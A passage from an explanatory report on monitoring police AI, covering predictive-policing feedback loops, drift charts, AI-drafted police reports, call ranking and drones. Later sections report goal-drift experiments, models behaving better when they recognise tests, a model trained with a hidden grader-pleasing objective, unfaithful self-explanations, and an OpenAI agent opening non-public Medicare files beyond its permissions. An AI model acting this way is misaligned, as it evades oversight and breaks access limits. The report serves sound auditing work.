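| Share after weighting | 47.6% | 52.4% |

Weighting recovers the true shares. Ensign and colleagues got the same effect by discarding records at random, more often in the area with more patrols. A city could do this without the vendor's help by filtering the data before the software receives it. In year-long simulations with PredPol's algorithm, forecasts from unfiltered data varied widely from run to run. Filtering kept them around the correct rate, though still with a lot of noise.

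Some of that noise is unavoidable. Area A's estimate now rests on ten crimes, each counted ten times, so a few unusual days can change it a lot. The department also needs to know where its officers went and which crimes they discovered themselves. Weighting can't help with an area that police never visit, because there are no discoveries there to weight.

### What if residents report the crimes?

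The simple urn model leaves out 911 calls. Residents can report a burglary whether or not a patrol is nearby, so much of the data in a real system doesn't depend on where officers went. Ensign and colleagues added such reports to the model and concluded that they weaken the feedback loop but do not remove it.

How much of the loop remains depends on the numbers. With reports and discoveries weighted equally, the formula gives B 53.6 percent of patrols instead of the correct 52.4 percent. For the two Oakland areas, it gives the busier one about 60 percent instead of 56.7. These errors are small compared with a runaway loop that sends every patrol to one area, so the objection is a good one for crimes that residents reliably report.

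But the model assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate. In a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, software that learned only from victims' reports marked fewer hot spots in districts where people report less, regardless of how much crime occurred there. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, Lum writes that even if the data represents crime well at the start, it stops doing so once patrols follow the forecasts and find additional crime. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field experiment in Pittsburgh, acknowledges that this feedback loop is most likely with victimless offenses such as drug possession, where officers have more discretion.

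Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, tested the loop on real crime records from Baltimore. They ran 300 simulated days of patrols under eight combinations of force size, type of crime and data source. In half of these, the software also received reports from residents, who reported 40 percent of crimes. They compared PredPol's algorithm with ordinary hot spots policing, which sends officers where recorded crime is densest.

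Under PredPol's algorithm, the distribution of police among neighborhoods became more unequal in all eight settings, including those with resident reports. Under hot spots policing, this inequality grew in six of the eight settings with a month of data and in three with a longer history. But PredPol's algorithm was still fairer and more accurate on average in most settings. A city that went back from forecasting to hot spot maps because of the feedback loop would still have the loop and might get worse results.

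The direction of the bias varied too. With records of aggravated assault, PredPol's algorithm shifted patrols toward Black neighborhoods, but with records of all crimes it mostly shifted them toward white ones. In some settings the racial gap narrowed for a while, but it could reverse if the trend continued. Auditors who check only for the pattern that Lum and Isaac found in Oakland could miss a feedback loop that shifts patrols in the opposite direction.

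The Baltimore simulation treats recorded crime as all the crime there was, and its patrols never deter anyone. Crime patterns also changed during the 300 days, so the loop may not account for all of the growing inequality.

There is less evidence from real patrols. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler's *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* reports a randomized trial in which an algorithm picked the hot spots on some days and human analysts picked them on others. The racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. As Semsar and colleagues point out, the trial did not track where patrols concentrated over a long period. Analysts who work from the same police records as the algorithm may also share its bias, which the comparison would then not reveal.

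A city can check its own data for the feedback loop by separating the crimes that residents reported from those that officers discovered. If a district's share of discovered crimes rises year after year while its share of reported crimes stays level, the patrols are probably causing the increase.

### When the inputs change

Most other drift monitors compare recent figures with a baseline. The cheapest look only at a system's inputs, so they need no ground truth. A common one is the population stability index, which banks use to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people on whom they built a credit score. The analyst sorts the inputs into bands and calculates, for each band,

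(*a* − *b*) × ln(*a* / *b*)

where *b* is the band's share of inputs in the baseline period, *a* is its share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. The index is the sum over all bands. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 calls for an investigation.

Eastmere could have used this index to notice the freight yard that disturbed its gunshot detector. The table sorts the loud sounds that reach the microphones by time of day:

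| Time of day | Baseline share | Share this month | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |
| 6 p.m. to midnight | 45% | 30% | 0.061 |
| Midnight to 6 a.m. | 25% | 50% | 0.173 |
| Index | | | 0.275 |

The index passes 0.25 within a month, before anyone has counted shell casings. This doesn't show that the alerts have become worse, because the software might be correctly dismissing every clang from the railcars. The index also can't detect a change that doesn't affect the distribution across the bands. If fireworks replaced gunfire at the same hours of the night, it would stay near zero.

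Small samples also inflate the index. With ten bands and only 100 sounds in the current month, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.09. An analyst who applied the rule of thumb without checking the sample size would often see moderate drift where there was none.

### When the results change

To learn whether the alerts are getting worse, Eastmere has to track outcomes, such as the share of alerts that officers confirm. A rule that triggers an alarm after any bad week would react to bad luck, while a rule that waits for a terrible week could miss a modest decline that lasts. The cumulative sum chart, which factories use to monitor production, avoids both problems by adding up small shortfalls:

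*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + (*m* − *x*ₜ) − *k*)

Here *m* is the normal confirmed share, *x*ₜ is the share in week *t*, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. *S* starts at zero and never falls below it, so a run of good weeks can't offset a later decline. The alarm goes off when *S* rises above a limit, *h*.

Suppose officers normally confirm 20 percent of alerts, so *m* = 0.20, and Eastmere chooses *k* = 0.03 and *h* = 0.10. If the confirmed share then drops to 14 percent and stays there, each week adds 0.20 − 0.14 − 0.03 = 0.03 to the sum. The sum is 0.03 after the first week, 0.06 after the second and 0.09 after the third. In the fourth week it reaches 0.12, which is above the limit of 0.10.

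The share of alerts that officers confirm varies from week to week, so the city has to choose between a quick alarm and a reliable one. The next table assumes 100 alerts a week. The last column shows how often the alarm would go off if officers still confirmed 20 percent on average.

| Limit *h* | Alarm after a steady drop to 14% | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2nd week | About 9 months |
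| 0.10 | 4th week | More than 6 years |
| 0.20 | 7th week | More than 200 years |

For a gunshot detector, the middle row seems reasonable. Two extra weeks of delay do limited harm, but staff who had to investigate a false alarm every nine months might stop taking the chart seriously. The choice could be different for software that leads directly to arrests.

The number of alerts matters as much as the limit. At 25 alerts a week, the middle setting would give a false alarm about every three months, because a weekly share based on so few alerts varies a lot by chance. San Jose had only about six gunshot alerts a week in 2023, so updating a chart after every 50 alerts would work better there than updating it weekly.

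The allowance limits how small a change the chart can detect. A lasting drop from 20 to 18 percent is smaller than *k*, so the sum would tend to fall back to zero, and the decline could go unnoticed for years. A smaller *k* would catch it, but the city would have to raise *h* to keep false alarms rare, and that would delay the alarm.

Late information delays the alarm further. If a laboratory needs two weeks to match casings to a shooting, the alarm in the worked example comes in the sixth week. Fireworks around holidays such as July 4 may also set off the alarm by producing many alerts that officers can't confirm. A separate baseline for those periods would help.

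An alarm shows only that the figure has changed. If a new sergeant told officers to spend five minutes looking for casings instead of 20, the confirmed share would drop even though the sensors worked as well as before.

### What the monitors cannot see

A chart that compares a system with its own past can't show that the system was bad from the beginning. In New York's sample, police confirmed between 8 and 20 percent of gunshot alerts. If the city set *m* at 13 percent because that was the usual figure, the chart might never raise an alarm, even if 13 percent wasn't good enough. Eastmere could partly solve this by setting *m* at the level the vendor promised, so that a system that never reached it would trigger the alarm soon after installation.

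The chart also omits anything police never looked at. Suppose a third of Eastmere's microphones fail. The detector sends a third fewer alerts, but officers still confirm 20 percent of the alerts they receive. Shootings near the failed microphones don't count against the system because they produced no alert. The stability index would probably catch this failure if its bands were neighborhoods instead of hours of the day.

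For crime forecasts, the feedback loop can make a failing system appear to improve. In the urn example, once 90 percent of patrols go to area B, 91 percent of recorded crimes come from B. A department that tested the forecast "most crime will be in B" against its own records would see the forecast's apparent accuracy rise from about 52 percent to 91 percent, although the actual distribution of crime between areas had not changed.

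Neither monitor can detect function creep from the system's performance alone, but the stability index can help if the analyst applies it to the stated reasons in the search log. In Eastmere's invented log, comparing the third year's mix of reasons with the first year's gives an index of about 0.88 when the school residency checks and the vague reasons are grouped in one band. The checks need a shared band because there were none in the first year and the formula can't divide by zero. Against the second year, the index is only 0.22, which is below the usual threshold for an investigation, so the baseline should stay at the first year.

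Performance is only one of the things a city could monitor. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divide monitoring after deployment into six categories. In Eastmere, each would ask a different question:

| NIST category | A question for Eastmere |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Do officers still confirm as many gunshot alerts as before? |
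| Operational | Are all the microphones online? |
| Human factors | Do reviewers still compare the faces in each match? |
| Security | Can outsiders open the drones' video feeds? |
| Compliance | Do searches follow the use policy? |
| Large-scale impacts | Are fewer people hurt? |

The stability index and the cumulative sum chart mostly belong to the first category, where they can detect data drift. Function creep would normally fall under compliance, and proxy failure under large-scale impacts.

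The NIST report surveys problems and does not test solutions. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with more than 250 participants. It focuses on generative AI, meaning models that produce text or images, but many of the difficulties it lists also apply to gunshot sensors. Participants complained about missing ground truth, uncertain baselines, and the lack of trusted standards for what to measure and how. Police departments that have no monitoring plan share that problem with much of the AI industry.

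### Random samples and fixed test sets

A random audit sample supplies some of the missing ground truth. Each month, Eastmere could draw 30 gunshot alerts and 30 sounds that the software dismissed, and have someone investigate all 60 thoroughly, checking any video from nearby. The dismissed sounds matter because ordinary police work never checks them. Because the investigators follow the same procedure every month, a sergeant's order about casings would not affect the results. Random samples of search logs have the same advantage, but both kinds of sample can miss rare events.

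The equivalent for forecasts is to send a small share of patrols, perhaps 5 percent, to randomly chosen places. Police would then visit every area occasionally, so no area's patrol rate would be zero and the department could use those rates to weight the incidents it discovers. Without these patrols, the department has little way to learn that a supposedly quiet area has changed, though some of them would pass through quiet streets while a busier district waited.

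A fixed test set helps to separate changes in the software from changes in the city. It is a collection of examples whose correct answers are known, such as 500 recordings of gunfire, fireworks and backfiring cars. The city runs the same set when it buys the system and again after every update. If the score falls, the city can rule out the weather, the freight yard and the police, because none of them can alter an old recording. Together with the live results, the score narrows down the cause:

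| | Live results steady | Live results worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Test score steady** | No sign of drift | Conditions or police practice probably changed |
| **Test score worse** | The update did damage that hasn't shown up yet | The update is the likely cause |

The city should compare the detector's results on individual recordings as well as its total score. An update might fix 30 mistakes on fireworks and introduce 30 new ones on gunfire. The total score would be the same, but the detector would now miss shootings it used to catch.

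The test set has to stay secret from the vendor, whose engineers could otherwise tune the software to those 500 recordings. The set also becomes outdated. Eastmere's original set contains no railcars, so a steady score doesn't show how the software handles them. The city can add a second set with new sounds, but it should keep the first one unchanged so that it can compare scores from different years.

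All this depends on knowing when an update happened. A version record lists the software version and settings that produced each output. If the cumulative sum starts climbing in the second week of March, and the record shows that the vendor lowered the detection threshold on March 9, staff know to check that change first. Without the record, they might spend months looking for a cause in the neighborhood. For a system like ShotSpotter, the record should also cover changes to the staff who listen to the recordings and to their instructions, since these can change the alerts as much as new code can.

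Participants in the NIST workshops said it was hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to check that new features comply with policy before anyone uses them. A record that the vendor controls may also omit changes the vendor considers minor. Mountain View's nationwide search setting might never have appeared in a list of software versions, because turning it on didn't require a new version. The city can check for such changes by saving a copy of all the settings every week and comparing it with the previous copy.

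### Thresholds that require action

A monitor is of little use if nobody has to act on its alarms. Participants in the NIST workshops wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction, and they asked who can act when a monitor detects a problem. A city can set the thresholds and name the people responsible in its use policy. Eastmere's policy might require the police department's technology manager to investigate any alarm within two weeks and publish the cause. If the monitored figure hadn't recovered after two months, the system would be shut down unless the council voted to keep it.

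The policy must also define the figure exactly. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that auditing a running system means estimating the risk that it has broken a specified limit, using evidence that may be noisy, late or missing. They illustrate the need for a clear limit with COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organization ProPublica found that its false positive rate differed between Black and white defendants. The developer replied that the software was fair by another measure, which compares how often people with the same score reoffend. ProPublica and the developer had not agreed on what counted as a failure.

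A threshold can itself lead to proxy failure. If a falling confirmed share could shut down the gunshot detector, officers who like it might start counting a single vague witness as confirmation. The vendor might also send only the most obvious alerts, which would raise the confirmed share while the detector missed more shootings. Eastmere could make both harder by tracking missed shootings on a second chart and having someone outside the police department investigate the monthly sample.

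## What changes when the system is a general-purpose model or acts by itself?

A fixed test set works for a gunshot detector because each recording has one right answer. There is no single right summary of a 20-minute argument between neighbors, and two accurate ones may have almost no sentences in common. A summary can also mislead even if every fact it states is correct, for example by omitting that there was a knife. Vendors now sell police software that writes this kind of text using general-purpose models, usually large language models, which can follow instructions to do many different tasks. Some systems also act without waiting for anyone's approval.

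### The argument for a pause

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that police should stop using general-purpose models in operations for now. Their paper is a University of Leeds preprint and has not yet been peer-reviewed. It starts from the accuracy, lack of bias, explanation and accountability that official guidance on police AI usually calls for. Engineers who build a tool for one task, such as comparing faces, have to define a correct answer and measure errors to train it. That work also lets other people check the tool, but a general-purpose model comes without it.

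| | Tool built for one task | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Anyone can count errors against an answer fixed in advance | Open-ended text has no agreed standard of correctness |
| Bias | Auditors compare error rates between groups | Bias can lie in the wording, as when one group is "aggressive" and another "distressed" |
| Explanation | Analysts change an input and see whether the score changes | The model writes a fluent justification that may not match how it reached the result |
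| Accountability | The tool gives a score and a person makes the decision | The model does the analysis too, in persuasive prose |

Building a face matcher takes labeled data, specialists and money, so a police force has only a few such tools and reviewers can roughly keep up. With a general-purpose model, a new use takes only a typed request. This makes function creep very easy, since a model that a council approved for drafting emails can also rank suspects if somebody asks it to.

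Relins and Birks reject the two usual remedies, expert evaluation and human review. They argue that experts can't evaluate these models for police work because the field has no agreed criteria or methods, and that a reviewer can find the mistakes in a long analysis only by redoing it, which uses up the time the software was supposed to save. They want the pause to last until researchers have methods and findings for particular police tasks. An independent body would decide when the evidence is good enough, and would reassess it whenever a model changes.

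The comparison is slightly too favorable to the older tools. Relins and Birks acknowledge that some of those tools did harm, but some also went unchecked for years, like the forecasting software in Los Angeles, even though their narrow tasks made it possible for cities to check them.

### Can a city test one task?

A city that buys a general-purpose model for a specific task, such as summarizing emergency calls, can test it on that task with labeled samples. Suppose Eastmere takes 500 old recordings and has experienced dispatchers list the facts that matter in each, such as the address, any injuries and any weapons. Staff then count how many of those facts the model's summaries get right or leave out, and how many false ones they add. The city can then calculate an error rate and break it down by neighborhood or by the caller's language.

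But an average can hide the errors that matter most. If 10 of the 500 calls involve a weapon and the model reports all ten correctly, it could still be missing up to about 26 percent of weapons. As with samples of search logs, Eastmere would need about 300 weapon calls without a miss to lower that limit to 1 percent. It could find enough weapon calls by searching its archive for them.

Relins and Birks argue that a system counts as general-purpose if any step uses a general-purpose model, however narrow the product looks, because the system inherits the model's weaknesses. They cite a 2025 study by Rein in which models' code often passed automated tests but was still unfit for use. A call summary could likewise get full marks on Eastmere's checklist even if it mentioned the gun only in its last sentence. The score also applies to only one version of the model, so the city would have to repeat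 the test after each update.

The reply seems right about short factual outputs but much weaker for open-ended judgments, such as whether a child is safe at home. Experts could disagree about the correct answer, and a missing detail might change it. A ban on all operational use therefore looks too broad for a tool that extracts addresses, but reasonable for one that writes risk assessments.

The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Relins and Birks would end the pause once there is good evidence for specific uses, and Eastmere's test would start to provide it. The test needs only old recordings, so the city can run it before any dispatcher relies on the model. Relins and Birks are probably right that the evidence should come first. Once staff depend on a tool and the chief has promised savings, a bad test result is much harder to act on.

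### Police reports

Axon, which EFF describes as the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, sells a report-writing tool called Draft One. It uses a version of ChatGPT to draft reports from a camera's audio. It doesn't process the video, so it can't detect a gesture that nobody mentioned aloud. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), an officer can request a draft about five minutes after the recording stops. The draft has marked gaps where facts are missing. The officer edits it and types their name under a statement that the report is accurate.

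The officer was at the scene, so they can check the draft report against their own memory without redoing an analysis. Relins and Birks leave this advantage of human review out of their argument. The officer still has to read the draft carefully, though, and in Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026), Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs, warns that officers who have seen dozens of good drafts may stop looking closely (a form of automation bias).

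The errors can be serious. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes an Australian test of Draft One on a past case. The tool wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. According to the officer who reviewed the recording, she had said there were no threats. The case shows that a draft can reverse the meaning of a statement and still read well, though one case can't give an error rate.

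Axon offers settings meant to keep officers reading the text. One inserts absurd sentences, such as a line about squirrels working as spies, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. This can reveal that an officer skimmed the text, but an absurd sentence is far easier to spot than a missing "no." Another setting requires officers to change between 10 and 40 percent of the words. Moving words counts as a change, so an officer could meet the target by reordering sentences without correcting anything, which would be a small case of proxy failure.

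#### What record remains

In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation found that Draft One, Axon's tool for drafting police reports, kept no copy of its original draft. An Axon product manager had told a roundtable that this was "by design," because the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers. If a report contained a false statement, nobody could tell from the records whether the officer or the software had written it. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, couldn't produce a list of the reports that officers had written with the tool. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found more than 3,000 such reports from a four-month period, because it required a disclosure in each one and could search for the disclosure's wording.

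Some of this is now out of date. Axon's guide, revised in May 2026, describes a usage report that covers all of a department's officers and an option to keep each original draft. The option is off by default and available only in the United States. It doesn't save the officer's intermediate versions, but an auditor can compare the original draft with the final report. With a few hundred such pairs, a department could measure how often officers correct a fact and how often they only fix the grammar.

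California's SB 524, in force since January 2026 as *Penal Code section 13663*, requires police departments to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the official report. The official report must name the AI program and carry the officer's signature. The department must also record who used the program and which footage the draft was based on. The draft doesn't count as the officer's own statement.

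The law has some gaps:

- It doesn't require a record of the model's version, so if errors rose after an update, the files might not show which reports came from the new model.
- A department can let officers create a draft from spoken or typed notes, with no footage at all. Axon doesn't store those notes, so an auditor would have nothing to compare the draft with.
- The law's definition covers software that drafts reports from camera recordings or from an officer's dictation. An officer who types notes into an ordinary chatbot may fall outside it.

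Axon's settings can also conflict with the law. One deletes a saved draft when the department deletes the footage, which may be years before the department deletes the report. Axon tells departments to leave that setting off if their policy is to keep reports longer than footage.

According to EFF's comparison of the two states, Utah's law requires a disclaimer and a certificate of accuracy, but EFF does not mention a requirement to keep the draft. In July 2026, The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* reported that at least these two states had laws on AI-written reports.

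#### Who can stop it

An officer can discard a draft, and a department can turn the tool off for certain kinds of incident. By default, Draft One does not write about felonies or arrests. If an officer gets around this by describing the incident differently, the audit log records the change. A police chief can also refuse the technology altogether. San Diego's police department told its officers in December 2025 that it had authorized no AI tools for writing reports, according to Police1's *San Diego PD prohibits use of AI in report writing*. In King County, Washington, the prosecutor's office won't accept narratives that police wrote with AI.

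Judges can refuse to rely on a police report that AI helped write. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* covers two rulings from November 2026 by Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner in Maricopa County, Arizona. In the first, a state trooper had used a tool called Truleo to write up a drunk-driving arrest. Fenzel couldn't tell how much of the account the software had written, found no probable cause, and released the suspect.

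In the second case, which involved Draft One, Fenzel rejected a felony assault charge against a woman in Gilbert because the report lacked facts that the charge required. He accepted the misdemeanor charges but gave the evidence less weight because he didn't know how much the AI had contributed. Draft One's default settings would have blocked a report on a felony arrest, so the department had presumably changed them. Gilbert police say they know of no other commissioner in the county who has raised these concerns, so the rulings may not mean much for other courts.

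Two days before the Gilbert arrest, the county attorney's office emailed police agencies a draft disclosure for officers. In it, the officer states that they used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid" for things like grammar and organization. An officer who let Draft One write the whole narrative from a recording probably couldn't sign that truthfully. A saved first draft would answer Fenzel's question much better than a general disclaimer.

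The main reason to buy the tool is to save time, so whether all this is worth the trouble depends partly on how much time the tool saves. EFF found conflicting results from different departments, and Fradella and White write that studies have found no time savings.

### Emergency calls

An error in a police report can be corrected before trial, but an error in an emergency call summary may lead a dispatcher to send the wrong help within a minute. How easily a person can intervene depends on what the software does. If it only summarizes or translates, the dispatcher is still listening and can ignore the text. If it ranks calls by urgency, the dispatcher can correct only the calls they look at, so an urgent call wrongly ranked 40th may wait a long time. If it answers a non-urgent line by itself, the caller may be the only person who can intervene, by asking for a human.

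Emergency calls have a great advantage for auditors because the center normally records the audio. A city can listen again months later and decide what the summary should have said. It also needs to save the text and rank exactly as the dispatcher saw them, along with the model's version and any changes the dispatcher made. Otherwise, a summary that the software silently updated during the call would look better in the audit than it did when the dispatcher used it.

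Relins and Birks give the example of software that seems to sort incoming reports sensibly but lowers the priority of a type of crime that mostly affects one group. The later police record might not expose this. Suppose Eastmere's model ranks a woman's call about her ex-husband as low priority. Officers arrive two hours later, after the man has left, and record that nothing was happening. The low rank then looks correct, partly because it caused the delay.

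Eastmere could break this feedback loop by having an experienced dispatcher listen immediately to a random 2 percent of the calls that the model ranks low. It could also replay old calls with one detail changed, such as the neighborhood, and see whether the rank changes. This would test for bias better than asking the model direct questions about it. Relins and Birks cite research in which language models passed direct tests for bias but still associated race with crime and weapons. A rank is a simple output, so the city can measure it much as it would a score from an older tool.

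Rules for these systems differ by jurisdiction. The EU lists ranking emergency calls as a high-risk use, while San Francisco's ordinance may not cover it.

### Drones that launch themselves

Relins and Birks's argument doesn't really apply to the software that steers a drone, because that software does one task and engineers can test it by counting crashes and missed landings. The process that triggers the launch is harder to assess. If Eastmere's system launches a drone whenever a language model's summary of a call mentions a weapon, then by their rule the whole process counts as general-purpose, because one step in it is general-purpose. A mistake in the summary could then send a drone over someone's house before anyone had read it.

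Several decisions follow one another in such a flight, and Eastmere would need a way to stop each one:

| Decision | Who can stop it | Record needed afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | A pilot, if the drone waits for approval | The call or alert that triggered it, and the software version |
| Choice of target | A pilot watching that drone's video | Each person or car the software followed, and who confirmed it |
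| Staying in the air | A pilot, or an automatic time limit | Flight path and camera direction |
| Closing the call | A dispatcher who checks the video | The video and the reason for closing |

A pilot's power to stop a drone is a weaker safeguard when the pilot is watching several at once, as Fresno's system allows. Suppose an Eastmere pilot has four drones in the air and looks at each for 15 seconds in turn. Each drone then flies unwatched for 45 seconds of every minute, long enough to cover half a mile at 40 miles an hour.

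It also matters what the system does when its operator doesn't respond. If a drone keeps following a car until the pilot objects, a distracted pilot has in effect approved the pursuit. The drone could instead turn back unless the pilot confirms the target within 20 seconds. This design would lose some real suspects, but it requires a person to decide whether the pursuit continues and leaves a record of that decision.

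Ordinary flight logs record where a drone went but not why it followed one car rather than another. Berkeley's proposed requirement that bidders list every action their system can take without real-time authorization would help, because a city can't require approval for actions it doesn't know about.

### Experiments on goal drift

Goal drift, in which a system moves away from the goal it was given, is different from an error such as a drone following the wrong car. To measure goal drift, Arike and colleagues put four language models in charge of an imaginary investment fund. Each model got a goal, such as keeping the carbon emissions of the fund's companies low, and then traded stocks over many simulated quarters.

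Meanwhile, the researchers tried to pull the models toward the opposite goal, profit. They sent news articles about successful competitors and emails from unhappy investors, but never a direct order to change the goal. In another version, they told the model to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. They measured drift by comparing each run with an undisturbed one:

drift = share of money invested according to the goal in the undisturbed run − the same share under pressure

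If a model put 80 percent of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60 percent under pressure, its drift was 0.2. If it did better under pressure, the researchers counted the drift as zero.

All four models drifted in at least some conditions. Their scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with a plain instruction to maximize profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 with a plain instruction to minimize emissions. A more forceful instruction to treat the assigned goal as the only one and ignore the other reduced drift significantly in every case. Any city that writes instructions for an agent could easily do the same.

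Forceful instructions did not fully prevent drift when the models had to switch goals. GPT-4o mini, the weakest, drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best, never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs and only occasionally failed to sell those it already held. The models seemed to be copying the pattern of their earlier actions, although the evidence for this is only suggestive. The researchers also tested whether the models had lost track of an instruction given long before, and found little support for that.

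Drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through action, which matters for monitoring. Suppose Eastmere tells an agent to hold all noise complaints during a storm and release them afterward. If the agent never releases them, the log contains no improper action, so an auditor would have to check for missing actions.

The researchers acknowledge that the experiment used simple agents from 2024, gave them two completely opposite goals, and applied more persistent pressure than an agent would normally face. Newer models do better under this kind of pressure, but in the similar simulation by Menon and colleagues, they often drifted too when they took over the work of a weaker agent that had drifted. A city might create this situation without noticing, for example by using a cheap model overnight and a better one during the day.

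### Why a good test result may not last

A model can look reliable in one test and unreliable in another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best record in Arike and colleagues' goal-switching test, but when given a plain instruction to maximize profit, it had a drift score above 0.9, among the worst. The result depended on the wording of the instruction and the choice of goal. A vendor could truthfully report the first result to a city whose instructions were closer to those that produced the second.

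The results of Menon and colleagues support the same conclusion. An agent that passes a test on its own may fail when it takes over another agent's work, so the test should include the handover. Real tasks can also run much longer than tests. A model might recognize that it is being tested, for instance because the names and addresses look invented, and behave better than it would in real use. A city that uses an agent should therefore keep checking a sample of its real work.

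A test can also fail because nobody knows what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a language model to do whatever it had learned would score well with the software that grades models during training, an objective its users wouldn't want. Four teams that didn't know the objective then searched for it. The three that found it could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, while the fourth could only question the model from outside.

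One unsuccessful team is not proof that questioning can't work. Still, a city that buys a product built on another company's model is usually in that fourth team's position. Relins and Birks make the same point about police forces that reach a commercial model over the internet. A contract could give an independent auditor deeper access, if the vendor has it to give. (The planted objective isn't an example of goal drift, since the researchers put it there in training and the model didn't acquire it during a task.)

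The model's own account of its reasoning is easier evidence to get, but it is only partly reliable. In a 2026 review, Relins and Birks cite experiments in which models gave coherent step-by-step explanations that left out what had determined the answer. A 2025 study found the same in models already in commercial use. If a dispatcher asks why a call ranked low, the software may give a sensible reason that had nothing to do with the ranking.

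The written record is still worth keeping. Arike and colleagues asked each model to state its goal at the end of the simulation, and models that had drifted more were more likely to state the wrong one. If an agent was told to merge duplicates but writes that its job is to reduce the backlog, a supervisor should stop it and investigate. The supervisor should check what the agent did even if it states the right goal.

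### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which reconstructs the case from documents released to parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. The website was not part of a police or city safety system.

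| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent opened the files |
| August 12 at the latest | OpenAI's security staff had documented the incident |
| September 10 | OpenAI emailed a government mailbox for security tips from the public |
| September 11 | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, saw the email |
| September 15 | They confirmed the weakness in the website |
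| About September 19 | The prime minister's office learned of it |
| September 24 | The government announced it |

(Other accounts date the access to June 18, probably because of the time difference with the United States. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) puts OpenAI's discovery on August 11.)

The incident went undetected for almost eight weeks. The government's own systems never raised the alarm, and the government will investigate why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI had a record of what the agent did, but found the incident only when it reviewed billions of test and training runs. It started that review after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports. Without that attack, OpenAI might have found the incident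 even later.

OpenAI took another four weeks to notify the government. It said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts," according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable after a search of that size, but the company could have sent a short warning in August and the details later. Its email then went unread for almost 36 hours because it was sent to a public mailbox. A city could avoid that part of the delay by naming a contact and a deadline in its contract, but Services Australia had no such contract covering a stranger's agent.

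The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI says the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company found no sign of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor."

This failure also doesn't look like goal drift, because as far as the published account shows, the agent was still trying to answer the question about medical spending when it went past the website's restrictions. An auditor who compared its final answer with its assignment might have found nothing wrong. To catch this kind of failure, the auditor has to compare each step with the agent's permissions.

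Neither the Medicare case nor the experiments by Arike, Menon and their colleagues document goal drift in a deployed city safety system, but they don't rule it out. To detect it, a city would need the agent's original instructions, every later message it received and a dated list of its actions. Someone would also have to read a sample of these records without waiting for another incident.

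## Who discovers failures, and what makes a city act on them?

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in its own records. People may learn of a failure in a police system from an internal audit, an alert from the vendor's software, a victim's complaint, a whistleblower, a journalist, a public records request, or documents that a department must hand over in court. A city that relies on only one of these will miss some kinds of failure. Even when someone finds a fault, the people who run the system may not fix it, as happened with a face-matching algorithm that British police knew was biased.

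### How plate reader cases came to light

The Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm that is suing Norfolk, Virginia, and San Jose over their plate readers, keeps a public list of cases called *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). (ALPR stands for automated license plate reader.) It had 197 entries by September 2026, from officers who stalked former partners to cameras that misread a plate. By a count of the entries, only about 33 include how someone discovered the case:

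| How the case came to light | Entries |
|---|---|
| Audit or review | 16 |
| Complaint by a victim or another member of the public | 6 |
| Journalist | 6 |
| Records request or advocacy group | 4 |
| Investigation of another officer | 1 |
| Vendor alert, whistleblower or court disclosure | 0 |
| Not given | 164 |

Audits account for about half of the 33, but the true share is probably lower. A department that catches its own officer has good reason to mention the audit, while a complaint from an ex-wife may reach the press only as "an investigation."

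The zeros are misleading too. The sheriff of Bibb County, Georgia, credited Flock's Audit Assistance tool with exposing three deputies, but the database leaves that out. Whistleblowers usually want to stay anonymous, so a case that began with a colleague's tip can look like any other. In Baytown, Texas, the police chief announced an investigation after receiving allegations, which could have come from anyone. Court disclosure in the institute's own lawsuit showed that three reasons ("cj," "stolen" and "inv") accounted for nearly a third of Norfolk's 230,000 searches over two years. One officer had repeatedly typed "la la la la" as a reason without anyone noticing.

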